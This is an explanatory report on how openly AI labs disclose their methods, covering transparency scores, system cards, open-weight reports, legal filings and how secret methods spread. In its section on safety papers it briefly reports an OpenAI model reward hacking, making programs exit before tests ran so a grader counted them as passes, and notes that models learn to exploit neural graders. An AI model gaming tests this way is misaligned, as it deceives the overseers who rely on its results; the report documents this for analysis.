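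Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, objected that startups have moved their research to blog posts and technical reports, which Ioannidis and colleagues did not track. Ghosh calls this move the "blogification" of research. Peer review can take months or years, and startups don't want to wait. He thinks where a company publishes matters much less than whether it releases enough code, data or model parameters for others to check its work and build on it.

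He is right that a count without blog posts misses a lot of what these companies make public. A blog post can contain as much technical detail as a paper. But nobody outside the company has to review it first, and it can easily leave out numbers a reader would need, as OpenAI's graphs for o1 did. So as companies move from papers to blogs, the number of papers becomes a worse measure of their research activity, but the blog posts don't necessarily make up for what outsiders have lost.

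The same article offers an economic reason why companies publish less. Drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, but Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas says AI companies have learned that they gain little from disclosing technical advances. Google, for example, patented parts of the Transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta doubts that anybody is paying Google for them. The lack of reward doesn't seem to deter every company equally. In Ioannidis's sample, companies based in China consistently published more papers than American ones.

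### Has disclosure fallen?

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers from Stanford and other universities score AI companies out of 100, giving one point for each item of information a company discloses about its flagship model and its practices. The items cover 15 areas, including how the company acquires data, who can use the model and how the company monitors it after release (Stanford HAI, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, 2025). The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

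The industry's scores lost nearly all of their earlier gains in a single year, but the index also changed in 2025. The researchers revised its indicators for the first time, so some of the drop may only mean that the indicators became harder to meet. They also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, all of which scored in the bottom half.

The new companies can't account for the whole drop. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Even if Alibaba and DeepSeek had also scored 14, the other nine companies would have averaged only about 52, compared with 58 the year before. But this kind of calculation can't remove the effect of the new indicators, so the size of the real decline is unknown.

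The ranking is more convincing than the average, because harder questions would lower everyone's score but would not obviously reverse the order. Of the six companies that the researchers scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023 and last and second-to-last in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, went from second-to-last to first. Some of the scores also reflect concrete events. Meta, which fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was so late with the documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers complained.

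IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, so a large company can score well. It was the only company to disclose enough for outsiders to replicate its training data. The five scored members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, scored in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

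Training data and training compute matter more than the average for following algorithmic progress, and Stanford HAI lists both among the subjects on which the whole industry is opaque. Many of these subjects have been opaque in every edition. Ten of the 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also disclosed nothing about energy use, which could have been another rough way to estimate compute.

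Conference papers have gone in the opposite direction. Coakley and colleagues found that the share of experimental papers that provided their code and used open datasets rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They checked only whether a paper linked to code, so an incomplete program counted as much as a complete one. They also compared industry and academic papers on seven kinds of documentation, such as code, data and hardware, at each conference in each year. University papers were usually better documented until 2017, and industry papers were more often better documented from 2018, but over the whole period the difference was small enough to be chance.

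Companies' papers became better documented as the companies became more secretive. Coakley and colleagues plausibly suggest that the papers companies still submit may be essentially academic research, or may describe material that no longer gives them an advantage. If a lab stops publishing its most valuable work, its remaining papers will be more open on average even though the lab is disclosing less, and a reader who looked only at those papers could easily conclude that industry was opening up.

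### Less information about open models

Even among open-weight models, users are increasingly downloading ones whose training data are undisclosed. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analyzed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. To avoid counting automatic repeats, they counted at most one download of each model per user per day. They paid trained annotators to record what developers had disclosed about the models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in any week. There were 2,875 of these models, and they made up about half of all downloads.

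| Share of downloads | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with disclosed and available training data | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Models with undisclosed training data | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |
| Models made by companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |

By 2025, models with undisclosed training data had overtaken those with disclosed and available data for the first time. Longpre and colleagues consider models with undisclosed data open-weight but not open source, because the usual definition of open-source AI requires detailed information about the training data.

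The percentages are shares of downloads, so they can change even if no developer changes its policy. Before 2023, many downloads went to small models that classify or search text, such as Google's BERT. Then image generators became popular, and hobbyists began to upload thousands of customized versions. Companies' share of downloads was 24 percentage points lower in 2023 than in the period up to 2022, and the share going to models with available data was 21 points lower. Much of that early decline in disclosure could therefore come from a change in who was making the popular models.

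That explanation fits the latest drop less well. Between 2024 and 2025, companies' share of downloads fell by about 5 percentage points, while the share with available training data fell by nearly 14. Part of the difference probably comes from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models, which together accounted for 14% of downloads in the most recent year. Stanford HAI describes both developers as quite opaque about how they work.

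## What do the documents that still appear reveal?

### System cards

The leading labs release a system card with nearly every major model, and most of the card is about how the model behaves. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI spends 28 pages on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning and about one on data and training. Its description of the data has also become vaguer. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI listed the public internet, partner companies, and people such as users and trainers as sources, but for Astra it mentions only "diverse datasets." In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the November 2026 version of Anthropic's training section and earlier ones.

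OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, follows the same plan, with one section on data and training and many on dangerous abilities and safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In the 2025 version of OpenAI's risk framework, "High" meant that a model helped each of its researchers about as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. An outsider can reasonably conclude that Astra is speeding up OpenAI's research, but can't tell by how much or what it has helped the company discover.

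Anthropic's cards contain more direct evidence about pace. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many benchmarks into a single number, the AECI. Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, scored 161.98, compared with 160.73 for Opus 5 and 159.46 for Mythos 5. Anthropic concludes that capabilities made a one-time jump with an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and that progress has since continued at the old rate. The scores are consistent with that, but their error bars are nine to eleven points wide, so differences of a point or two can't rule out a moderate change in the rate.

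Anthropic also measures how much AI speeds up its own research, but it removed many of those measurements from the public version of its risk report because it considers them sensitive. Readers get the company's conclusion that AI has not caused a sustained doubling of its pace, but not most of the data behind it. (Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic made the wrong call on this for Mythos 5.2.) The September card also shows that Anthropic has trained two models it does not plan to release, which it calls only Model 1 and Model 2.

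Test scores are becoming less useful for judging how fast AI labs are progressing. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model of that name, lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A much better model could hardly score higher on these tests. Anthropic has stopped running some of its automated tests of AI research ability because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them.

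Prices offer a rough hint about efficiency. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!* Five months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) listed prices of $8 and $40 for a more capable model that writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1. Better methods could explain this, but so could newer chips, a smaller model or a lower profit margin.

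Anyone who relies on system cards should save copies. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three different days in September 2026. It corrected health scores from a misconfigured test and removed a graph it thought was confusing.

### Reports on open-weight models

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the architecture of two open-weight models quite thoroughly. The larger model is a mixture of experts with 116.8 billion parameters in 36 layers. Each layer contains 128 small networks, called experts, and a router picks four of them for each token, so only 5.1 billion parameters are active at a time.

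OpenAI also describes how the model handles long texts. Attention over a whole document takes a lot of computation, so half of the layers attend only to a window of 128 tokens. The model tracks word order by rotating the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, and a published method called YaRN extends this scheme to 131,072 tokens. OpenAI also released the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

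The training data gets much less space. OpenAI mentions "trillions of tokens" of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. It says its reinforcement learning techniques were "similar" to those used for o3, one of its closed models, but doesn't explain what they were.

OpenAI did disclose that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 chips. An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so the most the run could have used is

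2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations

Real training runs reach only part of a chip's top speed. At 10% to 40% of that speed, the total would be between 0.75 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If all of that went into pretraining, the compute rule with 5.1 billion active parameters gives between 24 and 97 trillion tokens of training text. So readers can estimate the compute to within a factor of about four, but they know very little about the data.

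Some signs suggest that gpt-oss shows how OpenAI was building its best models in 2025. Its tokenizer extends the one for GPT-4o and o4-mini, and the larger model nearly matched o4-mini, which OpenAI had released only four months earlier. But nearly every component that OpenAI describes in detail was already public. The alternating attention pattern, for example, comes from GPT-3. gpt-oss also has a knowledge cutoff of June 2024, fourteen months before its release.

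When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it mostly described what anyone could learn by downloading the model, and it withheld its reinforcement learning methods, which the download doesn't reveal. The model is therefore good evidence of the least OpenAI could do by August 2025, which was to get close to o4-mini's performance with 5.1 billion active parameters. Its private methods may have been considerably better.

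### Detailed reports from other developers

Developers outside the leading three still publish full accounts of how they build large models. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a report of more than 100 pages from June 2026, describes a reasoning model with 962 billion parameters, of which 34.7 billion are active. Microsoft pretrained it on about 8,000 NVIDIA GB200 chips, using 30 trillion tokens and then another 3.55 trillion with more science, math and code. Applying the compute rule to these figures gives about 7.0 × 10²⁴ operations.

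Microsoft also explains how it decides whether a new idea is worth adopting, which amounts to measuring algorithmic progress inside a company. It first trains its current design at a range of sizes and fits the results to the curve

L = AC^−α + E

where L is the loss, C is the training cost and the other letters are constants. Suppose a modified design reaches a loss of L₁ at a cost of C₁. Solving the curve for C gives the cost at which the old design would have done equally well, and dividing by C₁ gives the efficiency gain:

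EG = [A / (L₁ − E)]^(1/α) / C₁

A gain of 2 means the old design would have needed twice the budget. Microsoft repeats the comparison at several model sizes because many improvements shrink as models grow.

One test compared Microsoft's layout, which alternates expert layers with ordinary ones, with a version that had experts in every layer. When that version included one expert shared by all tokens, its efficiency gain was 1.03 measured in operations but only 0.82 measured in training time. It needed slightly fewer operations but ran more slowly on real chips, so Microsoft kept its own layout. An outsider who counted only operations would have chosen the version with experts in every layer.

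The report also shows that compute estimates based on the old rule of 20 tokens per parameter can be far too low. Microsoft usually tests new architectures at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, which it considers close to the best ratio, but it used about 865 in the final model's main training run. It accepted the extra training cost to get a smaller model that would be cheaper to run. Someone who knew only the active parameter count and assumed 20 tokens per parameter would have underestimated that run's compute by a factor of more than 40.

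Two Chinese reports, DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025), give parameter and token counts and describe architecture and training in detail. Both are less specific about where the training text came from.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
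| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.1% | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% | "Trillions" | 0.75 to 3 × 10²⁴ |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 962 billion | 34.7 billion | 3.6% | 33.6 trillion | 7.0 × 10²⁴ |

All four models use between 3% and 6% of their parameters for each token. Google has confirmed that its closed Gemini 3 Pro is also a mixture of experts, but the similarity among the four is weak evidence that closed models use a similar share. Companies that read one another's reports tend to make similar choices, and these four developers did not reach their designs independently. Microsoft credits its attention pattern to Google's open-weight Gemma 3 and its method of compressing data for the experts to NVIDIA. It also cites DeepSeek and Moonshot for making the first layer an ordinary one, and it uses a tokenizer from OpenAI.

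These reports also describe models some way behind the frontier. Microsoft considers MAI-Thinking-1 competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's best model at the time. The reports are a good record of what a well-funded team could do without access to the leading labs' secrets.

### Safety papers

Safety researchers often have to describe a model's training to explain what went wrong with it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reported that an OpenAI model training on programming tasks had learned to cheat by making its programs quit before the tests had run, which the grader counted as a pass. The paper was about catching such cheating, but it also revealed that OpenAI trained its reasoning models on programming tasks with automatic tests, and that the tests were flawed. OpenAI's system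 cards describe reinforcement learning in much less concrete terms.

The safety chapters of system cards sometimes contain similar details. OpenAI says it trained Astra against GPT-Red, an AI system that invents attacks on other models, and kept some attackers out of training to test whether the defenses generalized. It also attributes Astra's better alignment to changes from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. It doesn't say how it changed the data mix, a detail that would probably interest competitors.

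Published safety research used to reveal even more. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as a way to make AI systems follow human wishes and became a standard step in building commercial chatbots. A lab that makes a comparable discovery today has a commercial reason to keep it private, even if the discovery comes from its safety researchers.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had recently left OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. This may have happened without anyone suppressing the work, because writing a paper takes weeks and many results are too small to be worth the effort. Companies also risk bad publicity when they report that their own models misbehave. His remark isn't enough to tell which of these reasons applies, and he was describing only one lab.

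Anthropic doesn't publish all its safety research either, although it told Albergotti in early 2024 that it was committed to doing so. Its measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research are safety evidence, since the company uses them to decide whether a model is dangerous. Competitors could also use them to judge how fast Anthropic is moving, and many of the measurements are redacted in the risk report.

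### Scientific results from unreleased models

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that had solved or made progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them. The number of problems attempted is unusually useful to know, because companies often announce a model's successes without mentioning how many problems it failed to solve.

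About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proofs, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). So OpenAI clearly had a model that could do research mathematics on a large scale by early October. The single prompts also make it unlikely that the model needed much coaching from mathematicians. But readers can't tell from a finished proof how large the model was, how OpenAI trained it or how long it ran, since an hour of work and a week of work could produce the same proof.

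Google DeepMind's two number theory papers of December 2, 2026, are harder to interpret. One proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts the statistics of class groups. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (Radar Digital, 2026) credits a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems, but that can't show how much of the result was due to the model, to the way DeepMind organized the agents, or to Pagano.

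Such results can become public quickly. *Frontier models, transparency and trust* (Hammersley, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on social media during the World Cup final in July 2026. Roughly, the conjecture stated that polynomial maps of a certain kind can always be reversed. Alpöge's map sends two points, (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2), to the same place, so it can't be reversed. Anyone could check this in minutes, and other mathematicians were writing about it within a day.

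Alpöge had used Claude Fable 5, which was already available to the public. Hammersley worries more about the advantage that company researchers get from models nobody else can use. For outsiders tracking those models, a scientific result gives the latest date an ability could have emerged, but the lab may have had it for months.

### Talks, author lists and job postings

Lab researchers still speak at conferences, and their talks can include opinions and predictions that would not fit in a paper. But even a very well-informed speaker can be a poor guide to what the labs will find next. At NeurIPS in December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start his own company, predicted that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on. Listeners could easily have taken this as inside information that pretraining was nearing its limits. Labs did put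 more effort into reinforcement learning afterward, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026 than in the years before.

Workshops are smaller meetings, often attached to the big conferences, with lighter review and more unfinished work. A workshop paper can therefore appear earlier than a full conference paper, but a company that vets its research papers for secrets presumably vets workshop papers too.

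Author lists show who works on what. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture in 2023, but the technical report listed contributors by team and named an attention architecture lead in the long-context group. A reader could infer that OpenAI had put real effort into making attention work on long documents, but not what the team had come up with.

Job postings are more systematic evidence, because every company has to describe the people it wants to hire. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analyzed open positions at leading labs in early March 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. Research made up 12% of the openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share for sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

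Research can shrink as a share of a lab's openings even when the lab hires more researchers than before, if it also hires hundreds of salespeople. These percentages therefore do not mean that the labs were losing interest in research. OpenAI's 21 openings for work on its own chips were 3% of its total, so it must have had around 700 openings, about 50 of them in research.

The job descriptions are more informative about methods. Anthropic was hiring for a team that builds reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model can practice) and for another, called Universes, that makes very realistic settings for long tasks. OpenAI wanted researchers for a "Synthetic RL" team to work on self-play, simulators and machine-generated feedback. Both companies evidently expected to make more progress by giving models more and better tasks to practice on. OpenAI also seemed to want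 to rely less on human graders. xAI, by contrast, advertised 27 jobs in human data, though other labs may have outsourced that work.

Denain and Hutcheson acknowledge the limits of this method. Twenty openings may belong to a large team that is growing or to one that doesn't exist yet, and one posting may lead to ten hires or none. Postings also reflect what a company hopes to do, so they are an early clue to its direction but not evidence that the work succeeded.

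### Documents required by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. The European Union's AI Act covers a much wider range of general-purpose models and has stricter rules for the most powerful. Anthropic describes how it complies with both laws in its Frontier Compliance Framework.

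| | SB 53 (large developers) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Public | A safety framework; for each new frontier model, its intended uses, restrictions and a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | A summary of the training content |
| For regulators only | Summaries of the risks from using models internally; reports of critical safety incidents | On request: architecture, parameter count, training methods, data, training compute and energy use |
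| Trade secrets | Companies may redact them from published documents, but must describe the redactions and give reasons as far as they can | Companies may describe the data in general terms; officials must keep confidential what they receive |

European regulators can request nearly everything OpenAI withheld about GPT-4, and an outsider with that information could measure algorithmic progress fairly well. The public gets only the summary of training content. California's SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish any of the technical numbers. The reports most relevant to unreleased models go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them out of public records.

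Careful readers can still learn something from legally required documents. A company that publishes a framework because SB 53 applies to it confirms that it has at least begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, over 300 times as many as GPT-3. This is only a lower limit on training compute, but system cards rarely include even that.

On the European form, developers also state whether a model is a modified version of an earlier one. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) says that GPT-5.2 is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. This suggests a new pretraining run, which the version number alone would not have shown. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI discloses more than a million hours of video, some of it only as transcripts, captions or metadata. As with text, this is the highest range on the form.

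These summaries are less useful because they can come out late. The one for GPT-5.2 is dated July 30, 2026, more than seven months after the model's release and three days before the European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the rules.

### Capability and method

Labs still publish plenty of evidence of what their models can do, because customers won't pay for a model without some idea of its abilities. Outsiders can often check these claims by using the model or reading a proof. When Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, it advertised the models without helping anyone build a rival.

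Evidence about methods is scarce for the same commercial reasons. Publishing a better training technique helps competitors, and outsiders usually can't work out the technique from the finished model. The labs also haven't published how much computation went into the best models of late 2026, so outsiders can't easily tell whether those models improved because of new ideas or more computation.

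## How long do unpublished methods stay secret?

A lab that keeps a method unpublished can still lose exclusive use of it within months. The case with the clearest dates is the use of reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a working method a little over four months later. But journalists had heard about related work inside OpenAI as early as November 2023, and counting from then, the gap was fourteen months.

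### From Q* to R1

The first public hint was a Reuters story, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023). Two anonymous sources said that OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a dangerous discovery shortly before it fired chief executive Sam Altman. One source described a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), in which a model with vast computing resources had solved some math problems. The source said the model performed math only at the level of grade-school students, but the researchers were very optimistic about where the project would lead. Reuters could not verify the model's abilities or see the letter.

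The letter is the least supported part of the story. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* reported that the board never received one about Q*. The project has somewhat better support. According to one of the sources, OpenAI acknowledged Q* in a message to its staff, although a spokesperson said the message only alerted them to media stories and didn't comment on their accuracy. Several sources also confirmed that OpenAI had an "AI scientist" team trying to improve the reasoning of existing models. Reuters did not explain how Q* worked. The shared focus on math and reasoning makes a link to o1 plausible, but this story alone can't establish it.

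OpenAI announced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reporting that the model solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, an exam for very strong high-school math students, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. DeepSeek's R1 reached 79.8% on the same exam, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) described its training in detail. The team published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in Nature in September 2025.

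| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Report on Q* (November 2023) | Release of o1 (September 2024) | Nearly 10 months |
| Report on Q* (November 2023) | R1 preprint (January 2025) | 14 months |
| Release of o1 (September 2024) | R1 preprint (January 2025) | A little over 4 months |
| Release of o1 (September 2024) | R1 in a journal (September 2025) | 12 months |

The four-month figure is the right measure of how long OpenAI kept the method to itself once competitors knew it worked. DeepSeek took even less time to build a competitive model. In November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI's release, it previewed one that beat the early version of o1 on math.

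Fourteen months is the better figure for judging how far the public record lagged behind the lab, but it is also much less certain. What OpenAI had in November 2023 could apparently do only grade-school math, so it was not yet the finished method behind o1, and some of the fourteen months went into developing the idea rather than hiding it. But the work must have started before the leak, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how long before.

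OpenAI had already announced o3, the successor to o1, on December 20, 2024, a month before outsiders could read a full recipe for a model like o1 in the R1 paper.

### What R1 confirmed about the method

DeepSeek began with an experiment called R1-Zero. It took a pretrained model, gave it problems in math, programming and logic, and had it write 16 answers to each one. A simple program then rewarded answers that were correct and that kept the reasoning and the final answer in the required format. The training algorithm, GRPO, gives each answer a score called the advantage:

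A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. Suppose four answers are right and earn 1, and the other twelve earn 0. The mean is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the model to make the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the problem. The developer therefore needs problems that are hard for the model but not impossible.

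An older algorithm, PPO, uses a second neural network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO needs less computation because it compares the model's answers with one another instead. DeepSeek also did not use a neural network to grade the reasoning problems, because it had found that models learn to exploit such graders.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew much longer as the model began to check its work and try other approaches, without human examples of either. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added several thousand examples of readable reasoning, a reward for sticking to one language, and further rounds of training on general tasks.

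R1 showed that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is enough to produce reasoning like o1's, but not that OpenAI had used the same method. OpenAI may have started from human examples, rewarded individual steps or used a different algorithm. Its safety research revealed that it used programming tasks with automatic tests, which were also part of DeepSeek's method. How much compute OpenAI used is also unknown. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 and ten times as many for o1, but calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate."

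It is also unclear how independently DeepSeek developed R1. In January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. DeepSeek admitted that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denied adding any on purpose. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face told Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' replications suggested the recipe worked without OpenAI's data. For the question of secrecy, the replications matter more than the accusation, because DeepSeek published a method that others could use even if it did train on OpenAI's outputs.

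### The GPT-4 leak

GPT-4's architecture became known, or at least widely believed, through unofficial claims and hints. On June 20, 2023, fourteen weeks after the release, the entrepreneur George Hotz said that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts made of eight models with 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, who worked at Meta and had co-founded the programming framework PyTorch, replied that he might have heard the same. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) quotes him as saying that such information is "passed around but no one wants to say it out loud." Microsoft's head of AI for Bing had hinted at something similar the day before, according to The Algorithmic Bridge.

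In July the research firm SemiAnalysis published a fuller description. It reported that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, two of which process any given token. It put the training text at about 13 trillion tokens and the training cost at about $63 million. The two accounts give the same total size but different numbers of experts, so at least one was wrong about the number of experts.

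If the July figures are right, they reveal most of what OpenAI withheld from its technical report. Two experts together have 222 billion parameters, so the compute rule gives 6 × 222 billion parameters × 13 trillion tokens, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, before counting the parts of the network that every token uses. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵, but this doesn't independently confirm the leak, because Epoch probably relied on some of the same leaked numbers.

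OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed any of this. The best later evidence came from NVIDIA, which supplies OpenAI's chips. In March 2024 its chief executive showed a slide about a "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters, which many people took to be GPT-4, as Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) recounts. NVIDIA might have known the true size, or it might have repeated a rumor. Specialists now often use the 1.8 trillion figure without comment. GPT-4 probably was a very large mixture of experts, but the exact numbers are less certain.

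### How methods get out

The simplest channel, which Chintala's remark describes, is conversation between researchers who know one another at different companies. Researchers also change jobs. Someone who leaves OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI can't take the code but will remember which ideas worked and, just as usefully, which failed. Epoch points out that researchers also move to the richest labs, so those labs learn from new hires too.

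Independent rediscovery is easier once someone has shown that a result is possible. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile. After OpenAI showed that more reinforcement learning and longer thinking improved a model's answers, other labs could invest in the same direction with much less financial risk. DeepSeek already had part of the method, since its researchers had published GRPO in early 2024, before o1 came out. The same thing happened in biology with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although DeepMind had released little information by then.

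Outsiders can also work backward from a product's speed and price. To write each token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory. An NVIDIA H100 chip reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. If each parameter takes up one byte, eight of these chips can run a trillion-parameter model that uses all its parameters at no more than

8 × 3.35 trillion / 1 trillion ≈ 27 tokens per second

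OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at about human reading speed on older, slower chips, for six cents per thousand tokens. From this, SemiAnalysis concluded in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that the model must use only some of its parameters for each token. The argument is good if GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters, which SemiAnalysis assumed and OpenAI had not disclosed. A much smaller model that used all its parameters for each token could have been just as fast.

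Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, used the same approach on GPT-4o. OpenAI served it at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million tokens, compared with at most 55 tokens per second and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo. He estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, about an eighth of GPT-4's size, and warned that he could easily be off by a factor of two. He took GPT-4's size from the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion, so any error in the leak would carry over to his estimate. He also could not determine from speed and price how GPT-4o was trained, though he thought OpenAI had probably used a larger model to train it.

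Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, spreads capability without spreading the method. DeepSeek trained a much smaller model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, on R1's answers, and it scored 72.6% on the AIME, against 79.8% for R1. Epoch estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of distilling its models. But a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached only 28.9% after the same training, and Epoch expects that developers who want strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks will still have to do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves.

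### The gap between open and closed models

People often use the gap between open-weight and closed models to measure how long the labs' secrets last. In May 2026 Epoch put the average gap at four months, up from three months in its study covering January 2023 to October 2025. It measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, and counted the time since then as the day's gap.

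The result depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch used a generous standard, counting an open-weight model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scores. When it required a strictly higher score, the gap grew to six months. Newer estimates for particular fields are also longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months on a test of furniture assembly in September. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two groups on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers of open models may be training toward the public tests, in which case the shorter figures understate the gap.

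None of these figures measures how long a method stays secret. Even if everyone learned a new method on the day of a release, a company would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, as Epoch notes, so there would be a gap without any secrecy. Distillation can shrink the gap while the method stays hidden, and differences in computing power widen it. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, combined.

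The gap also depends on which companies release their models' weights. In late April 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI, about 8 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Meta's closed Muse Spark scored 155.1. If Meta had released its weights, the gap would have fallen to about 4 points, even though nobody would have learned anything about how OpenAI trains its models.

### Models that stay inside the labs

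All these comparisons count from the date a lab releases a model, but the lab has usually had the model for some time by then. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 mentions work on the model in early August 2022, seven months before its release. OpenAI announced o3 nearly four months before releasing it in April 2025. The model behind OpenAI's October math manuscripts was still unreleased seven weeks after they appeared.

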